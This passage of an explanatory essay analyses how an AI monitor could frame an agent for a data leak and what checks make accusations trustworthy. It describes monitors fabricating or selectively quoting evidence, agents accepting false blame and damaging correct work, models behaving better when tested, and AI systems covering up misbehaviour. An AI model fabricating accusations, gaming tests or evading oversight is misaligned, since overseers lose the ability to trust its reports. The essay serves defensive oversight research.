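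Rascagneres and Lee, researchers at Cisco's security group Talos, wrote that the attackers behind Olympic Destroyer had planted misleading evidence, and that people should question attributions based only on software. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites an October 2020 statement in which the UK government blamed Russia. Axios had warned that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or war.

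Kaspersky could recognise the wrong password because it had earlier Lazarus malware for comparison. To catch a monitor imitating A, the company would similarly need records of how A normally names files, groups its requests and recovers from errors. The forger may copy the detail that investigators usually check but miss the others.

### What forgery does to the odds

If attackers can copy a Rich header, the strength of a match depends on how often they do so. Before Soumenkov's discovery, the header looked like nearly perfect evidence because no unrelated file had ever matched it by accident.

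The same applies to the match between the monitor's script and A's transcript. That match appeared in 90% of guilty cases and 0.1% of innocent ones, which gave a likelihood ratio of 900 and raised the probability of A's guilt from 1.6% to about 93%. Now suppose that another 2% of innocent cases carry a forged match. The rate in innocent cases rises to 2.1%, and the ratio falls to 90 divided by 2.1, or about 43:

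**odds of guilt = 0.016 × 43 ≈ 0.69, a probability of about 41%**

About 119 of the 5,940 innocent agents accused with a working script now have a forged match, and 6 have an accidental one. Only about 86 guilty agents have a match, so most of the matching accusations are false. The 2% forgery rate is invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Innocent cases with a forged match | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt |
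|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 450 | 88% |
| 0.5% | 150 | 71% |
| 2% | 43 | 41% |
| 10% | 8.9 | 12% |

Requiring a more exact match no longer helps much, because a forger can copy every detail. If accidental matches disappeared but forgeries remained at 2%, the probability would rise only from 41% to 42%.

Testing causation may not correct the error either. If the forged transcript contains an export command, replaying the transcript will export the file, and removing that command will prevent the leak. Rerunning A from the same point and letting it choose again is more informative. If A never exports the file in 50 reruns, the recorded export looks doubtful, although A may have acted unusually that night.

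### When fabrication pays

Suppose the company pays the monitor v for each accusation it upholds and fines it c for each fabrication it exposes. For an AI system, these could be rewards and penalties during training. If d is the chance of exposure, and the company upholds every fabrication it doesn't expose, the monitor gains from fabricating when

**(1 − d)v > dc**

This is equivalent to d < v ÷ (v + c). With a fine nine times the reward, fabrication pays if the company exposes fewer than 10% of fabrications. If the company exposes only 2%, the fine must be more than 49 times the reward to make fabrication unprofitable.

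The threshold falls if the company also rejects some fabrications for lack of proof. If it upholds only half of those it fails to expose, the threshold drops from 10% to about 5%. The threshold rises if the monitor would be penalized for the truth. Suppose the monitor caused the leak with its own test and faces a penalty of 5v whether it confesses or the company finds out. With the same fine of 9v, blaming A leaves the monitor better off than confessing if the chance of exposure is below 40%.

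A fine also deters some kinds of framing better than others. A forged log entry is clearly a fabrication once someone finds it. But a selective quotation contains only true words, and the monitor can call the omission a mistake, so d may be close to zero, and then no fine would deter it.

A monitor could come to make false accusations without doing this calculation. If training rewards upheld accusations and people miss some false ones, training may reinforce whatever produced them, as it may have reinforced cheating by OpenAI's agents. Whether this would happen to a monitor is an open question.

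### Experiments on false accusation

There appears to be no documented case of a deployed monitor framing an agent, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful framing would look like a correct accusation. Experiments provide some evidence about whether language models can make false accusations and who believes them, but none of those described here both rewarded a monitor for convictions and gave it the means to plant evidence during ordinary work.

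Models make false accusations in games that reward doing so. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play Among Us inside Minecraft. In Among Us, hidden impostors try to kill the other players without being found out. The impostors accused other players, gave false eyewitness testimony and invented patterns to use as evidence.

Such behaviour shows that models can construct a false case, but it is poor evidence that a monitor would choose to, because the rules require the impostor to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) compares a model in this position to someone reading out a misleading script, and argues that assigning a goal to a character does not make it the model's own goal.

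Games are more useful for studying how models react to accusations. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, used 1,224 messages from Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly belong to a wolf team. They asked 40 open-weight models, playing as villagers, to rate from −3 to +3 how each message changed their suspicion of the accuser and the accused.

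A direct accusation from a villager raised suspicion of the target by an average of 0.98, compared with 0.74 for one from a wolf. When the model already trusted the accuser, accusations and milder suspicions from wolves had almost the same effect as those from villagers, at 0.96 and 0.94. Larger models resisted wolves they already distrusted, but not wolves they trusted. A company that asks a second AI to review its monitor's accusations should therefore be careful about presenting the monitor as a trusted source. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which may react differently.

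*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real work. The researchers gave agents coding and system administration tasks, waited until the work was correct, and then falsely blamed it for a later problem. The files the agents could read supported the original work, but the agents had no access to the facts that would have refuted the accusation. A careful agent would have left the work alone and asked for more evidence.

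The 14 models accepted the blame at rates ranging from 3.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 68.7% for the small model Qwen-3.5-9B, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 41%. A confession from A is therefore weak evidence if A runs on a model that often accepts false blame. If guilty agents confess 90% of the time, a confession is about 25 times as likely from a guilty agent as from an innocent one when the agent runs on Sonnet 5, but only 2.2 times as likely when it runs on GPT-5.6 Sol.

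A false accusation can also lead an innocent agent to do real harm. GPT-5.6 Sol damaged correct work in 48.2% of runs. In one run, it recognised that a website needed its security certificate setting but removed it anyway, which cut off secure access. If a monitor falsely blames A for opening the debug address, A may try to repair the service by deleting something important, and investigators will then find real damage in A's transcript. They need to check whether A caused the damage before or after the accusation.

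The evidence that agents shift blame to protect themselves is weaker. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents in a shared decision task took more credit for successes than blame for failures, but this bias was smaller than in humans. Arslan found no difference between how well agents traced faults to their own company and to others after accounting for how far each agent was from the point where the fault entered. Before that adjustment, with six companies in the chain, agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini were right 6.1% of the time about their own company and 37.2% about another.

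### Leniency towards similar models

Some researchers worry about the opposite problem, that monitors will excuse agents too readily. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judged the same action more leniently when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer use, where a monitor's judgement matters most. The paper also cites evidence that models prefer text written by models similar to themselves. This preference gives a company reason to be cautious about letting a model monitor copies of itself, although it doesn't show that the model would excuse a copy's harmful actions.

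Penalties for false accusations could make monitors even more lenient if the company can't distinguish framing from error. Suppose the company fines a monitor nine times the reward for any false accusation it discovers, but discovers only half of honest mistakes and rewards the rest as correct reports. A monitor that responds only to these payments would need to be more than 80% sure of an agent's guilt before it could expect to gain from reporting it. It would not report an agent that it estimated was 75% likely to be stealing data.

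Leniency towards one agent can also make another look guilty. Suppose A's transcript is lost and the monitor, which runs on the same model as B, searches B's transcript for the request that took the data. If the monitor searches without bias and finds nothing, the probability that A is guilty is about 85%, as calculated earlier. If it overlooks half of the matching requests because it tends to excuse B, finding nothing should raise the probability only to about 62%. A company that didn't know about the bias would still believe 85%, so A would look guiltier than the evidence warrants even though nobody tried to frame it.

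## Checks that make an accusation trustworthy

A monitor can frame an agent most convincingly when it can change things such as settings, transcripts or files the agent reads. The company can withhold that power and still let the monitor do its job. In the running example, the monitor would be allowed to read A's transcript, the code and the server logs, but not to change them. It would run its scripts only in a copy of the service and send its accusations only to humans.

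### Separating the roles

A read-only monitor can't open the debug address and wait for A to use it, leave a comment telling A to upload the customer table, or add a request to A's transcript. It also can't accuse A directly, which matters because agents sometimes damage correct work when someone falsely blames them.

The monitor's copy of the service should have no connection to the live one, so that a test can't cause the leak it is meant to explain. The company should also mark the copy by filling it with invented customers and labelling every request it receives. If someone connects the copy to the internet by mistake and data gets out, the invented names will show that it came from a test.

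These limits don't stop a monitor from quoting step 208 without step 209, leaving B off the list of suspects, or making an honest mistake. They also work only while the permissions stay as the company set them, so the monitor must have no control over the accounts that grant permissions.

A monitor with read-only access also can't stop a theft in progress. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI plans in the long term to have its internal monitor check agents' actions before they happen and block some of them. A company could allow this by letting the monitor send only a "pause" command to a small separate program that freezes the agent and logs the request. A dishonest monitor could still pause innocent agents, but it couldn't use the command to plant evidence.

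### Hash chains

An administrator or intruder might still alter the records after an incident. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same one. In a chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

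**h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)**

H is the hash function, and h_0 is the fixed value that starts the chain. The table shows a three-entry log before and after someone changes the second entry. The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| | Original entry | Hash | Altered log | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A contacts the debug address | 5c1a | A contacts the debug address | 5c1a |
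| 2 | Server returns a status page | e07b | Server returns 40,000 records | 91d4 |
| 3 | A runs the billing test | 3f62 | A runs the billing test | a8c9 |

The third entry is the same in both logs, but its hash differs because it depends on the second hash. If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates the chain will find the break at entry 2.

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the change, and the new chain will look valid. To expose this, someone else must already hold the original final hash, 3f62. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a defence for robots controlled by language models, therefore proposes signing the latest hash at intervals or depositing it with a separate trusted service. If the company deposits a hash every hour on the hour, a forger has from 02:14 until 03:00 to rewrite A's request undetected. *AuthGuard-R*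 suggests that high-risk systems deposit a hash after every privileged action.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces this old technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. The logs of a customer database contain customer data, which the company may later have to erase, and erasing it would break a chain calculated from the data itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that calculates each hash from a fingerprint of the content instead, so the company can delete the content without breaking the chain.

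A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the language model and its tools and usually writes the transcript. The harness kept a hash chain over its own record. They made it leave the model's reply out of that record in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false records after the harness wrote them.

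### A second record

To catch a false entry, investigators need another record from a program that neither the agent nor the monitor controls. Few companies are likely to have one. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen widely available frameworks for building agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Records can be wrong without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a popular research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected them and saved neither the model's message nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, 19 of 28 SWE-agent records in one set of runs looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made.

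Dai and colleagues kept a second record, which they call a ledger, at two points a harness can't avoid. One part logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other logged which programs started and which files changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the ledger, and had invented or rewritten anything that appeared only in its own record.

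They fixed the rules for this comparison before collecting 84 runs, then altered copies of the records. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 originals. Models that read records without the ledger did much worse. On another set, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals, so a company that relied on it would investigate many unaltered records.

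The comparison can fail if a forger knows its rules. In each of two rounds, Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to add an invented entry to each of 50 records. Across both rounds, the original rules caught all 65 invented entries that the model wrote from scratch but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. After the first round, the researchers changed one line so that each ledger entry could account for only one entry in the record. The stricter rules caught all 50 invented entries in the second round.

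If the company kept such a ledger for each agent, a request that the monitor had added to A's transcript would have no matching entry in A's ledger. The ledgers would also distinguish A from B, which the shared login doesn't. They wouldn't show who planted a comment that A read, so the company would still need the file's history.

Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that an operator keeps within its own systems. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this problem by retrieving the model vendor's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. A company could do the same in a dispute if its vendor keeps copies and will release them.

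### Deciding in advance which records count

Even if nobody has falsified the records, a monitor can pick only the ones that support its accusation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes fixing four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy in question, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding.

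Zhao imagines a firm whose agent may email documents to outsiders only if a person has approved the recipient and the attachment through a separate server. One email went to a press address after somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server had no record of an approval. That email proves a breach if the server's log is complete for the period. Zhao classes two other emails as undecidable. For one, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour. The other came from an account that other people could use, and no log identified the sender.

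A's investigators also need that third verdict. If A's transcript has a gap at 02:14, a monitor may present the gap as concealment, though it shows only that a record is missing. Zhao also shows that clearing an agent takes more evidence than convicting it. One authenticated action can prove a breach, but proving that A never broke the rule requires records that would have captured any breach. The company therefore shouldn't expect A to prove its innocence.

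### Having someone else run the replay

A team other than the one that runs the monitor should replay A's commands. It should restore the service from the company's own backups, because a copy built by the monitor might already have the debug address open. It should take the commands from the ledger, because a transcript could be forged.

The team can also work blind. Someone gives it the commands of A and B without the agents' names, and it reports which set reproduces the eight requests in the server log. Otherwise, an engineer who already believes A is guilty might accept a near match from A's commands.

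When the accused agent belongs to an AI company, outside investigators depend on that company's cooperation, as METR's did at OpenAI. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The reader argued that lawmakers should consider requiring this for serious incidents if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

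### Letting the accused agent answer

A judge is in a weak position when nobody answers an accusation. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy: one adviser argues for one answer. They compare it with debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A monitor that quotes only step 208 also obscures relevant evidence, which a defender could supply by quoting step 209.

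*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 507 people answered questions about unfamiliar science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. That group started ten points higher, so the final scores were only about nine points apart.

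*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing one adviser.

These results support letting an accused agent reply, but not convicting it because it lost an argument. Carro and colleagues' judges were wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. Combining several judges' separate answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the case after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. A company that uses a panel should therefore collect each member's verdict privately before the panel meets.

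Replacing the human judges with AI models is riskier. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Newer models may do better, but the company should test its chosen judge on cases with known answers.

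The need for a reply may grow as monitors become more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects to these comparisons because an adviser may perform artificially badly if it has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. That criticism is fair when the monitor is honest and usually right, but a monitor that is framing A really is arguing for an answer it has reason to think false.

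The company also has to decide who should reply. A may know why it acted, but it may lie if guilty or accept false blame if innocent. A second model from another developer, with the same read access as the monitor and instructions to defend A, avoids some of these problems. It should answer with evidence a human can check. For example, it could run the monitor's script on the service as it was at 02:14 and show that the script fails. The experiments on debate tested arguments about facts, so it is unclear how well their results apply to disputes that a test can settle.

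### Measuring false accusations

The company can measure how often a monitor accuses innocent agents by testing it on cases where the truth is known. To create these cases, the company runs agents in closed copies of its systems, keeps an independent record of what they do, and passes the transcripts to the monitor. Some of the innocent cases should be hard, such as one where the debug address is open but nobody uses it, one where an engineer has asked the agent to check that address, and one where data does leak but through a different agent.

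The company mixes these with planted guilty cases, because a monitor that never accused anyone would otherwise get a perfect score. The company should report false accusations and missed cases separately. Zhao shows how a combined score can mislead, using a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations, some of which give an agent more access than it needs. A set of five detection rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while a rule that flagged every configuration scored 0.601.

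Suppose the monitor makes no false accusations in 300 innocent cases. If its true rate of false accusation is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

**(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%**

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. One false accusation in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

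A false accusation rate of 1% can still be too high. If 10 of every 10,000 runs are guilty and the monitor catches 9 of them, it would also falsely accuse about 100 innocent runs, so only about 8% of its accusations would be correct. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 innocent cases without an error.

The cases also have to be independent. None of Dai and colleagues' 84 unaltered records was wrongly flagged. If the records were independent, the upper bound on the rate of wrong flags would be about 3.5%. But they came from only 14 tasks. If runs of the same task always gave the same result, the 84 records would count as 14 cases, and the bound would be about 19%.

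The more serious limit is that a monitor may recognise the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* states that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them, and that they can and do choose to behave better then. A monitor that reported honestly in tests and falsely elsewhere would pass all 300 cases. The company can make the tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks and mixing them into the monitor's ordinary work, but it can't be sure that the monitor was fooled.

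Test cases also deter fabrication if the monitor can't recognise them. With the fine in the earlier example, fabrication stops being profitable once the company exposes 10% of it. If one in five of the innocent cases the monitor sees is a test, each fabrication has at least a 20% chance of being exposed.

According to AINews, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories from ordinary use in about five months and raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. False alerts at that severity therefore affected fewer than one trajectory in 10,000. But these figures don't show what share of the alerts were false, which is what matters to an accused agent. Missed cases are even harder to count, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure them confidently in real traffic, IT Brief UK reports.

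### Matching the proof to the response

The company doesn't need the same evidence for everything it might do after the leak.

| Response | What the company has to establish | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaw | The harm is possible | A working exploit, whoever wrote it |
| Pause the agent or cut its access | The agent may well have done it | A credible match with the agent's recorded actions |
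| Retrain the agent or declare it misaligned | The agent caused the harm, and its motive is likely to lead to more | Independent reruns and tests of what it was aiming at |

Calling an agent misaligned means claiming that it pursues aims its developers didn't want, and that claim covers how it will behave in the future as well as what it did that night. The company also needs evidence of motive to retrain the agent, because it has to know what to change. Training A not to steal data would do little if A had uploaded the file to fix a billing test.

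A simple rule shows why the standards differ. The company should act when

**probability of guilt > cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly not acting)**

Suppose that pausing an innocent agent does 1 unit of harm and leaving a guilty one running does 20. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability of guilt is above 1/21, or about 5%. Based on the monitor's script alone, the probability that A was guilty was 1.6%, which is too low to justify a pause. A match with A's transcript raised it to 93%, or to 41% if 2% of innocent cases had a forged match, and both are well above the threshold.

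Once A has stopped, waiting does much less harm. If retraining an innocent agent does 50 units of harm and delaying a justified retraining does 5, the company should retrain A only if the probability that A exported the data and that the export made the difference is above 50/55, or about 91%. That probability was a little under 90%, even without any forgery. On these invented harm figures, the company should keep A paused and continue investigating.

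High standards of proof can let dangerous agents carry on. An investigation of motive can take months, and in that time a capable agent could do a great deal of harm or destroy the evidence against it. This is a good reason not to require full proof before acting. OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the earlier message-board run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The company can take reversible precautions without proving guilt. It can pause an agent, save its state and revoke its passwords on modest evidence, then restore everything if the suspicion proves wrong. If only the shared account's log survives and agents A and B are each about 48% likely to be guilty, the company can pause both, but it has no grounds for retraining either. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a similar precaution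 in August 2026, when it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards.

This reply works only if a pause is temporary and does little harm. Stopping an agent that schedules hospital operations could hurt people, and a dishonest monitor could disable a rival by accusing it every night. The company can limit the damage by having each pause expire after a day unless a human renews it, and by counting how many of each monitor's pauses were unjustified. For agents that can't safely stop, the company needs a replacement ready or a way to remove only the risky permissions.

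### What developers and official bodies did in 2026

Official rules have focused on logging. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. According to Zhao, the requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering.

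The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, goes further in a September 2026 draft on managing AI agents' identities. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records and states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But Zhao points out that the minimum fields for each record include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met the minimum could therefore show that A had sent a file but not who it was sent to. The draft is unfinished and has no legal force. A separate Internet-Draft defines a log format with hash chains and optional signatures.

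In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance on documenting AI models and datasets, but postponed guidance on whole systems. That leaves no defined place to record which monitor or approval step was in force during an incident.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI also tested its own new monitoring system for missed cases by replaying a small set of internal environments in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

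Outsiders have tested monitors too. In March, METR reported that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a Redwood Research employee, also found new vulnerabilities. METR argued that month that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A right of reply for accused agents, by contrast, still appears to be a research idea.
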